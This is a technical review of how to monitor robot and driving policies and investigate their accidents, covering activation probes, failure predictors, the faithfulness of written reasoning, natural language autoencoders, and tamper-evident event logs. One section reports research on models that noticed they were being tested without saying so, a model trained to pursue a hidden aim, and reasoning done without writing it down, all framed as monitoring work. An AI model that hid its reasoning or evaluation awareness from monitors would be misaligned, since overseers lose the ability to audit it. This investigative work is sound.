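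MIND's developers also found that limiting the monitor to named features did not make it worse at detecting failures in simulated tests. They ran π0.5 on four tasks with the objects moved and rotated, and compared MIND with a monitor that read the full activations. On 77 failures and 88 successes, the AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.991 for the named features and 0.988 for the full activations. MIND caught 99% of the failures and the other monitor caught 95%. MIND's false-alarm rate was 3%, compared with 6% for the other monitor, a difference of only two or three attempts.

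Results on a physical robot were much weaker. A robot arm running π0.5 did two tasks: putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and stacking cups. MIND's main version scored 0.70 and 0.60 on these tasks, and neither result was clearly better than chance. The version that did best on the stove task caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful runs. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to the operator stopping the arm about two seconds after each mistake, which left little failure data for the monitor to learn from. Recordings of failures in household use, such as a robot dropping a pan, could be equally short.

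MIND was also poor at identifying the type of failure. A language model wrote a diagnosis from the record of features, and its category matched the simulator's for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16 right. On the physical robot, the language model was right for 3 of 8 stove failures. It mainly confused lids that the robot never grasped with lids that it failed to place, because features for holding the lid fired briefly when the hand was empty. An investigator could make the same mistake about whether the robot ever held the pan.

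### Unfamiliar tasks

A household robot will encounter pans and kitchens that were not in its monitor's training data. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small recurrent network that reads activations from one layer and keeps a summary of earlier steps. They trained it on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, so that it would learn what precedes a failure instead of what a failure looks like. A Gemini model used video to mark when each failure occurred, at a cost of about one cent per failed attempt.

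Most earlier monitors set their alarm threshold to limit false alarms. VLA-TuG's threshold also has to catch a minimum share of failures before they happen. The user picks a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum early-detection rate β, and the calibration looks for a threshold that meets both with at least 90% probability. If it can't find one, it returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. A manufacturer would at least learn before selling the robot that the monitor couldn't meet the chosen rates.

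In runs where the calibration returned a threshold, the false-alarm limit and the early-detection rate both held every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of such runs and the early-detection rate in 57–90%. A common method that limits only false alarms met its target in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar tasks.

The two rates also put a lower limit on the probability that an alarm is correct. If a share π of all attempts fail,

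P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

As a robot gets better at its job, a larger share of its logged alarms will be false. For a robot that fails in 2% of its tasks, with α at 15% and β at 70%, the limit is only 9%. The limit was 58–71% in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, but far more than 2% of those attempts must have failed for it to be that high.

VLA-TuG's detection of unfamiliar failures was still modest. Its score was the average share of failures caught in time across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, a measure on which random alarms would score about 20% at most. When an entire skill was missing from the training data, VLA-TuG scored 39.0%, compared with 30.1% for SAFE, an earlier detector that also uses a policy's activations. On an unfamiliar task with a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8% and SAFE scored 25.1%.

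Progress probes transferred better. In simulation, their AUROC for distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones was 0.909, and 0.900 on tasks missing from their training data. On a real arm, where they had to distinguish failed moments from good ones, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.78 and 0.81. These probes may transfer better because most tasks involve reaching, grasping and placing in a similar order. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probes caught only 19% of failures in simulation by the middle of the attempt and 64% by the end.

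The progress probe did much worse than these averages on one task, which involved pouring coffee beans without spilling them. It scored 0.26, so it usually ranked good moments as worse than failed ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans change too little of the image to affect the activations much. The edge of a pan handle is also a small part of an image, so if they are right, the activations might not help the investigator at the stove. However, probes trained on other tasks scored 0.84 on the coffee bean task, so the activations may have contained a usable signal. Each task had only 20 test attempts.

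MIND had a similar blind spot with the cups. Its best version detected all six failures involving the second cup but missed the four attempts that went wrong at the first. Those four ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned about.

An auditor therefore needs to know whether the accident resembled the training data. Seligmann and colleagues compute a suitable measurement as part of their own failure detector. For each token's vector f in the policy's last layer, they calculate

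D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where μ is the average vector in the training data and Σ describes how its numbers vary together. They keep the largest value over all tokens. A high value means that the policy is in an unusual state, although they point out that an unusual state doesn't have to end in failure. A failing policy can also be in a state that looks normal, so they add a check for plans that keep changing from one chunk of actions to the next. Their detector needs no failed attempts for training.

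A robot could save this distance next to its other scores, which would take a few bytes per step. If the probe classified the handle as between the jaws while the distance was far above normal, the investigator would know not to rely on the probe. The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder could serve the same purpose.

### Running costs

A monitor that reads the policy's own activations is very fast because the robot has already computed them, but one with its own model of the world is much slower. Foresight, the failure predictor from Zhang and colleagues, takes 123 milliseconds to encode recent images and 60 to predict the effect of the planned actions, even on an H200, a data-centre GPU.

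| Monitor | What it reads | Processor | Added time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Policy's activations | RTX A6000 | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE, two versions | Policy's activations | H200 | 0.08 and 0.16 ms |
| VLA-TuG | Policy's activations | GPU | 0.12 ms |
| VLA-TuG | Policy's activations | CPU | 0.94 ms |
| Foresight, detector alone | World model's output | H200 | 0.08–0.91 ms |
| Foresight, complete | Images and planned actions | H200 | about 183 ms |
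| Robometer, a vision-language model that judges progress | Images | RTX A6000 | 550 ms |

VLA-TuG takes 0.12 milliseconds, which is 0.2% of the 54 milliseconds its policy needs for one call. Foresight takes 183 milliseconds, which would nearly double the stove robot's control step, and it would take longer on a robot's own computer than on an H200. Zhang and colleagues run Foresight only once per chunk of actions, which leaves more time, but they acknowledge that the delay makes it hard to use on a robot or for tasks that need fast reactions.

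The times come from different laboratories, which didn't all measure the same thing. STAC, a monitor that compares successive plans, took 21.3 milliseconds in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests and 0.4 milliseconds in Bhardwaj and colleagues'. The 0.4 figure probably leaves out the time to generate the extra plans. The figures for probes also leave out the slowdown that occurs if a hook prevents the engine from using its optimisations.

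Sparse autoencoders need more computation than probes. The part of Ahmed and colleagues' autoencoder that finds the active features has 67 million weights, about 1% as many as OpenVLA. Running it at every position should therefore add very roughly 1% to the policy's running time, or somewhat more if the engine runs it inefficiently.

Foresight needs only images and planned actions, which is more useful after an accident than before one. An investigator can then run it on a fast computer without access to the policy's weights or activations. Its assessment also doesn't depend on the network under investigation. But its training data has to include the kind of behaviour it is assessing. A version trained on π0.5 scored 0.94 on a simpler policy called ACT, while one trained on ACT scored 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes, which ACT rarely does,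 so the second version may have misclassified those recoveries as failures.

### Questions chosen before the accident

Suppose the stove robot saved a score for "gripper near handle" and another for "person within reach". The investigator finds a greasy film on the handle and wants to know whether the network mistook the reflection for an edge. Neither score would help, but a list of active features might if one of them responds to reflections. Someone would still have to work out, after the accident, what that feature means.

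If the robot also saved its inputs, the investigator could recompute the activations and train a new probe. The investigator could also check whether the replay reproduces the old scores. Without the inputs, the manufacturer has to keep every version of each probe, its training data and its error rates so that investigators can interpret the scores, because a probe trained for one version of the policy may not work on the next. VLA-TuG takes only 7 seconds to train, so the probes are easy to update.

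Saving one whole activation vector per step, from one layer at the last position, is a reasonable compromise. It takes up 147 MB an hour, and an investigator can train any number of new probes on the saved vectors later. Mahato and Ren kept their vectors, so they could retrain their probe for a different warning period without running the robot again. The main reason to save probe scores instead is privacy. A thousand scores per step would take up 36 MB an hour, so a manufacturer that planned to keep that many would save little space by discarding the vector.

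### Testing whether a feature caused the action

A probe or feature can track an action perfectly without causing it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues studied robots that mostly reached for the wrong object, even though probes could identify the right one from the robots' activations. So if a log shows "gripper closes next" turning on just before the gripper closes, it might have recorded the cause of the movement or only something that accompanies it.

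To test whether OpenVLA uses a feature, Ahmed and colleagues clamped it at 1.5 times the highest strength it had reached in training. This steered the robot's arm for twelve of fourteen motion concepts, and within 20 steps the arm ended up 5 to 22 centimetres from where it would otherwise have been. These results are good evidence that OpenVLA uses these features to control the arm.

It is less helpful for the pan, because all fourteen concepts describe movements or rotations of the arm and none describes closing the gripper. The clamping test also covers only decisions. Nobody clamped "gripper near bowl" to see whether the policy would close the gripper, even though the diagnosis of an early decision depends on that feature as much as on the other one.

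Ahmed and colleagues traced the reversed effect on π0.5 by calculating which change to the activations would strengthen each action. Every feature and probe that predicted the action well pointed slightly against that change, including those for closing the gripper. Misnamed features don't explain the reversal, since probes trained directly on labels show it too. For movement along +x, most of the features that pointed the right way were labeled −x, usually wrongly. When the researchers clamped one of these features, the share of steps along +x rose from 0.36 to 1.00, and the robot's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

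Clamping also shows what a feature can do when held at an unusually high strength for many steps. In the accident, "gripper closes next" may have been only weakly active for a single step, while something else in the network determined the choice. Replaying that step could test this. Ahmed and colleagues have so far clamped features only in simulation, not on a physical robot.

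## Using words as the record of reasoning

A sentence such as "the gripper is around the handle" needs no explanation, while a probe's score is useful only to someone who knows what the probe measures. Sentences also take little storage, and thousands of them fit in the space of one camera image. After an accident, an investigator might have both the reasoning that the policy wrote before it moved and another model's translation of the policy's activations. Both read like an account of what the robot was thinking, so they are easy to trust too much.

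### Reasoning written before an action

Plain OpenVLA writes no reasoning, but some newer policies do. Such a policy receives an observation o, writes a text z and then produces an action A:

π(A, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(A | z, o)

The last factor contains both z and o, so the network can compute the action from the text, the image or both.

DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters, writes a short text before each set of ten actions, which it produces in a single pass. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one text that it wrote for the task "turn on the stove". The text, about 300 characters long, gives rough positions for the stove, the knob and the robot's arm, names rotating the knob as the immediate goal, and ends with the command to turn it. If the robot wrote that much five times a second, it would produce only 5.4 MB an hour.

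Writing out reasoning adds more of a burden in time than in storage, because the policy has to decode roughly 75 tokens of text, compared with seven for a complete OpenVLA action. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that longer or more explicit reasoning doesn't in itself help a robot. It recommends using reasoning to shape what the network learns, without making the robot generate more text as it works. A robot built this way might perform better but leave less written reasoning to audit.

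If the robot writes out its reasoning, it should save that text. A replay may not reproduce it, because one rounding difference can change a word and everything that follows. An investigator who has the original text can feed it to the model unchanged.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy chooses its action. Reasoning is fully faithful only if changing it changes the action accordingly. For example, if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right.

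Their definition describes a driving policy as a chain:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → A

Here z₁ describes the scene, z₂ justifies the manoeuvre, z₃ names it, and A is the planned path, 24 points covering six seconds. The condition is that each depends only on the one before it. No practical policy could meet it exactly, because the words "keep lane" don't contain the curve of the road, just as "close the gripper" doesn't contain the position of a handle. Information from the image has to reach the action by some route other than the text, so a mistake can affect the action without appearing in the text.

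Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models. One was trained on annotated demonstrations, and the other had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs. An annotator read both versions' explanations for 200 scenes and judged whether they differed and whether they fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning improved the car's sideways position most reliably when it also improved the explanation, but it often improved the path when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. This is only weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because a model's steering can improve for reasons unrelated to its text.

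The researchers then looked for contradictions, using five checks that a faithful trace should pass. Each check compares a pair drawn from the image, the parts of the text and the path. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 40,000 traces, and Foutter and colleagues used the labels to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, to do the checking. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy on new traces was 87%.

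Next, they trained their own driving model with Pinocchio's verdicts as part of the reward. The table compares it with three other versions. All four were trained in the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. "VLM judge" means that a vision-language model rewarded reasoning that matched an expert's. The percentages are the share of traces that Gemini judged consistent.

| What has to agree | Demonstrations only | Rewarded for path accuracy | VLM judge | Pinocchio |
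|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Scene description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and named manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Named manoeuvre and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error (lower is better) | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

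The justification and the named manoeuvre agreed at least 95% of the time in every version. But in the version trained only on demonstrations, the path contradicted the justification more than half the time. Someone who compared only the justification and the named manoeuvre would have missed this.

This may be partly because of how the model learned to explain itself. A different model, Gemini, wrote the justifications in the driving model's training data after seeing the path the car actually took, and was instructed not to mention that path.

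Training with Pinocchio reduced the contradictions, but the path error was about 4% larger than that of the most accurate version. On 15,000 American scenes, Pinocchio's lead over the VLM judge was smaller, at 64.8% against 62.4%. Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts. Foutter and colleagues also point out that a policy can pass all five checks without using the text to compute its path. Training for consistency could therefore remove contradictions that an investigator could have used to spot a problem, without making the text a more accurate account of how the policy computes its path.

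### Painting in a hazard

A more demanding test altered the scene to see whether the text and the path would both change in response. Gemini edited hazards such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist into 66 of the German scenes, then judged the responses. The last column counts cases where the model recognised the hazard and changed its path because of it.

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, correctly linked |
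|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| VLM judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues report a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but this is about five scenes against three. If Pinocchio's text and path had responded independently, both would still have responded in about four of the 66 scenes by chance, although the joint measure is stricter than a simple overlap. The individual failures are more informative. When a cyclist appeared in the road, the version rewarded for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but then steered without braking.

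The models planned paths for recorded scenes but didn't drive them. The test also involved editing the image but not the written reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning influenced the path.

### Editing the reasoning itself

Trinh and colleagues tested that influence directly. They used ten simulated tasks that share one tabletop scene, so the robot could identify the task only from language. A program replaced object names in the instruction, in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

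| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the policy | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Written by the policy from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Replaced by the correct reasoning | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to a wrong instruction, and all ten tasks improved, so the text helped control the robot. But before running the test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5–15 points of normal, and it fell 38 points short. Their method of inserting text also duplicated some formatting markers, and they didn't measure how much this affected success.

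The attempts with a correct instruction and altered reasoning are the most worrying for an auditor, because the robot did the right task about three quarters of the time while its reasoning named the wrong objects throughout. On three other groups of tasks, where the robot needs language less because the scene narrows down what to do, altered reasoning lowered success by only 3.2 to 6.2 percentage points. A task involving a stove with a single pan on it is probably closer to those.

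Other policies may depend on their text far more. Trinh and colleagues cite a study in which the policy GraspVLA was given reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. A manufacturer would have to measure how much each policy's actions depend on its reasoning before an investigator could decide how much weight to give that reasoning.

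*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes finer edits to DeepThinkVLA's text, such as changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding" or "grasp" to "release". Deleting the reasoning changed the policy's output in 18.6% of cases, and replacing it with gibberish did so in 22.2%, so the policy was using the text. But none of the edits detectably changed how close the gripper came to the target object, and the largest average effect was 1.3 millimetres.

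At the stove, the gripper closed a few centimetres short of the handle. If DeepThinkVLA had been in control, its reasoning would have been more reliable evidence of which object the robot was reaching for than of why the gripper closed there.

### Translating activations into words

Written reasoning also leaves out anything a model works out without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, describing research at the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one household robot already uses GPT-6 Astra.

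*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) instead describes a method for generating the words from the activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the language model under study.

The researchers take the activation h at one token from one layer, often about two thirds of the way through the model. They insert it into a prompt for one copy, the verbalizer, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go. The prompt asks for a description of the vector, and the verbalizer writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the text without seeing h and produces a vector ĥ. The closer ĥ is to h, the better the score:

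score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Both copies train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to reduce its error. The verbalizer chooses separate words, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that gives the reconstructor a small error. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on passages that Claude Opus 4.5 has summarised. This preparation usually gives a score of 0.3–0.4, and full training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

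Nobody has to label activations for an NLA, so its descriptions can include things its developers never thought to look for. But the score doesn't directly reward the verbalizer for writing text that is true, or even readable.

### How Anthropic tested the translations

The two copies might have developed a private code in which harmless-looking words carried hidden information. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

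The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a rhyme to complete, the NLA's text suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in that text, changed related words too, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended.

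In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a calculation with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method that traces which features influence an output supported this. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

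Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA descriptions contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote down any suspicion. For comparison, the descriptions contained such signs in 4% of 50 ordinary coding sessions.

In another test, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. With NLAs, the auditors could find the cause of the problem without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

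### Invented and missing details

NLAs produce false statements at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. One NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage never named. The errors usually relate to the passage's subject, and the descriptions are right more often about broad themes than about names, quotations and other specifics.

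Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting true claims from a description tends to damage the reconstruction more. The effect of deletion is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. The researchers could establish both patterns only for claims about the text the model was reading, because they could check those against the text itself, whereas there is no equivalent record of what the model intended.

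NLAs also miss things. In one test, the model had written that it suspected an evaluation, but the suspicion didn't appear in the descriptions of the tokens right next to that statement. What NLAs detect also depends on the layer. In the model with the hidden aim, an NLA for a layer just before the middle picked up references to the aim, but one for a later layer did not.

Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey judged in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

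### Translating a robot's activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only language models, so their results don't show how well an NLA would work on a robot policy. The idea is plausible for OpenVLA because it contains a language model, but the engineers would have to adapt the training, since the preparatory summaries describe text and most of OpenVLA's tokens are image patches. Training on robot movements may also have weakened the model's ability to write, in which case the engineers might start the verbalizer from the original Llama 2. They would need a different starting point for π0's action expert, which produces movements and no text.

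Translation would also be too slow to run while the robot worked. A 500-token description is about 70 times as long as an OpenVLA action, so writing one would take roughly ten seconds on an RTX 4090. An investigator would need about 25 minutes to translate one activation from each of the 150 control steps before the pan fell. Translating every position in a single layer over those steps would mean 42,000 activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider more than about 10,000 impractical.

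The robot would gain little by storing translations instead of activations. A translation takes about 2 KB, and the activation vector it describes takes 8 KB. Saving the vector lets an investigator translate it several times, or use a better tool years later.

### The pan in two kinds of words

Suppose the robot ran a policy that generates written reasoning, and its last text before the accident was "The gripper is around the handle. Close the gripper." Investigators could establish from the log that the policy generated these words before the command, and from the video that they were false. They still couldn't conclude that the network had estimated the handle's position wrongly, because something else might have led it to close the gripper, and it might then have generated the sentence that usually goes with closing. The text could also have been several actions old by the time the gripper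 moved.

To find out whether the sentence affected the action, the investigator could replay the step with "around the handle" changed to "short of the handle". If the policy still chose to close the gripper, that part of the text probably didn't determine the choice. If it kept the gripper open, the investigator would also have to try harmless paraphrases and gibberish, to rule out a reaction to any unfamiliar wording. A probe for the handle's position would provide separate evidence of a misjudgement, as long as it read the image patches and not the sentence's tokens.

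An investigator might be able to translate an activation into words even if the robot had written nothing. Suppose a working NLA described the activation behind the gripper command as "object in hand, ready to lift". This would suggest that the network had mistaken the approach for a completed grasp, an explanation the investigator might not have considered. It would not prove this, because "in hand" could be an invented detail.

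The investigator could translate the same activation again, see whether the claim also appears at neighbouring steps, and check the descriptions against visible facts, such as whether the object was a pan or a bowl. A probe trained to recognise a held object would provide an independent check. To test for cause, the investigator could change "in hand" to "out of reach" in the description, convert both versions into vectors, and add the difference to the activation in a replay. The explanation would be much stronger if the policy then left the gripper open and random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

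This accident depended on a difference of centimetres, and neither record is well suited to distances that small. DeepThinkVLA's reasoning gives positions such as "right-middle", and NLAs are least reliable about specifics. The investigator would still need a numerical measurement to find the network's estimate of the distance between the jaws and the handle.

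## Event recorders for robots and vehicles, and what the law requires

Event recorders save selected data, mostly sensor readings, commands and movements, for an investigation after an accident. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. Cars carry a much simpler version, and researchers have drafted a standard for robots. For a robot working at a stove, a recorder could show when the gripper received the command to close and whether its motor carried it out. European law on logging requires broadly this kind of record and doesn't mention activations.

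### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they consider it unethical to deploy a robot without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people.

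The box receives data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision-making software but sends nothing back, so it can't affect the robot's behaviour. An activation recorder that delayed the model or changed how it rounds numbers would break this rule.

The draft defines three types of record:

| Record | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name, manufacturer and operator, and a person to contact |
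| Data data | One | How many robot records the box holds, and the dates of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Motor commands and positions, sensor readings, sound, camera stills, text commands and replies, decisions, battery and WiFi status |

When the storage is full, new robot data overwrite the oldest. Commands and actual positions have separate fields, so an investigator could tell a gripper that closed on command from one that closed because of a mechanical fault.

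However, the draft makes every field for sensors, motors and decisions optional. A robot data record needs little more than its size, the time and a checksum, so a recorder could comply with the draft and contain nothing about the robot's gripper.

The suggested sampling rates are also too slow to record a grasp in detail. The draft proposes recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds by default, and camera images perhaps every 10 seconds if the robot moves slowly. If a robot ran OpenVLA at five steps a second, the recorder would save a motor reading for one step in ten and an image for one step in fifty. A manufacturer could choose faster rates, but the draft stores images as JPEGs, which lose detail, so an investigator couldn't recompute the exact activations from them.

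One field in the draft holds a decision code and, optionally, a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and records "obstacle detected" as the reason. The robot can log this because a programmer wrote the rule that connects obstacles to turns. OpenVLA has no such rule, so its recorder could log "close gripper" as the decision but would have to leave the reason empty, which the draft allows. A policy that writes out its reasoning could fill in the reason, though perhaps with a sentence that had little influence on the action. The draft also lets manufacturers define their own fields, which could hold a probe's score or a TOPLOC fingerprint.

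The checksum can reveal accidental damage to a record, but not a deliberate change. It uses a non-cryptographic hash, so anyone who edits a record can calculate a matching checksum. The draft's sample log contains a record stamped almost 11 seconds earlier than the one before it, evidently a typing error. If a real log had the same problem, the checksum wouldn't help an investigator distinguish a clock fault from tampering.

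### An investigation of an invented fall

RoboTIPS, a five-year British research programme, developed the black box and a method for using it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the method on an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman who lives with an assistance robot, climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard and falls. The robot should raise the alarm but doesn't, and a neighbour eventually finds her.

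The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic, Rose's cleaner and her building manager. They also read the black box's data from the previous 24 hours. The robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links the sensors in Rose's home, including around the time she fell. Its camera and navigation sensors appeared to be producing faulty data. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection several times. The log contained no entry for the fall.

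These records showed the robot's state, but the investigators needed other evidence to explain it. The cleaner told them that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. They also found early on that Rose wasn't wearing her alarm bracelet, and they inferred that she hadn't understood the robot's requests for help.

The missing entry for the fall would have been ambiguous by itself, because the log would have the same gap whether the robot failed to notice the fall or the recorder failed to save the entry. The connection fault makes a missed detection much more likely, since the robot relied partly on the home's sensors to detect falls.

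The team then arranged the facts in a graph of causes. For each link, they asked whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph has two accidents at the top, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The robot contributed only to the second. The team recommended adding a backup mobile connection, sending fault reports to an engineer instead of Rose, and stopping use of the disinfectant.

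Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and the log, so the evidence probably fits together more neatly than it would in a real home. They planned a harder test with three staged accidents, using real robots and volunteers who would play the victims, witnesses and investigators.

Their method would work well for most of the accident at the stove, tracing it back from the owner's foot to the falling pan, then to the grip on the edge of the handle, and then to the command to close. The graph would stop there, because either a misjudged handle or a premature decision could explain the command, and the black box would contain nothing to show which it was.

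### Recorders in cars

New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder, and UN Regulation No. 160 sets out what it stores. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also requires cars that can take over driving to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which has a different purpose from the event data recorder.

| | Event data recorder | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Reconstructing a crash | Showing whether the driver or the system was in control |
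| What triggers a record | A change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, forwards or sideways; the firing of an airbag or similar restraint; the activation of pedestrian protection such as a pop-up bonnet | Switching the system on or off; a request for the driver to take over; a driver's override; an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum-risk stop; a detected collision; a severe failure |
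| What it stores | Speed, braking, accelerator position, acceleration, seat belts and airbag timing, with further items such as steering in some cars | The type of event, the reason where relevant, the date and the time to the second |

Event data recorders keep only a few seconds of data from before and during a crash. A DSSAD keeps a much longer history, but each entry contains very little information. A crash investigator could learn from the DSSAD that the system had asked the driver to take over, and from the event data recorder whether the driver braked.

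A household robot could use something like a DSSAD. If it switches between a VLA policy, an agent built on a large general model and a person controlling it remotely, a log of each handover would show which of them was in control when the gripper closed.

The car's crash trigger, which relies on sudden deceleration, would miss an accident in which the robot drops a pan, because the robot hardly changes speed. It can also miss collisions with pedestrians, which may slow a heavy car by much less than 8 km/h. The separate trigger for pedestrian protection catches some of these collisions, but only if the car has such equipment and it activates.

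Neither regulation requires these devices to save camera images or anything from inside a neural network. A manufacturer may record far more for its own purposes, as developers of self-driving cars commonly do, but an investigator can't assume the mandatory recorder holds that additional data.

### Sealing a log with hashes

A robot's manufacturer may have a strong interest in what the log contains, so a record for an investigation needs better protection than a checksum. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a protected log for software agents that call tools, edit files and delegate tasks. Each entry contains a cryptographic hash of the entry before it:

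prevᵢ = H(entryᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes the command in entry 40 from "close the gripper" to "stay open", the entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. Updating that copy changes the hash of entry 41, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log.

A forger who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash in moments, so the chain reveals tampering only if someone else has one of the original later hashes and the forger can't change that copy. A signature doesn't help if the forger also has the signing key, as a manufacturer might.

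The Agent Flight Recorder therefore sends a short summary outside the system after every 100 entries. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, M, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. The recorder combines M with the previous summary:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where ‖ means placing one value after the other. It then publishes the 32-byte result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers hold copies of. To prove later that an entry was in the batch, the operator supplies the seven hashes that connect it to M. The verifier doesn't need to see the other 99 entries, so an owner could show an investigator one command without revealing the rest of the evening.

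Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and counted how often each version of the system noticed.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
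| Keeping two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. This would be a problem after an accident, when the last entry may matter most.

The protection takes little time or storage. Recording an event took a median of 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes, or about 9 MB an hour at five events a second. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the program was preparing a signed summary. A delay that long would make the 182-millisecond control step estimated earlier miss its 200-millisecond deadline, so a robot would have to prepare the summary in the background.

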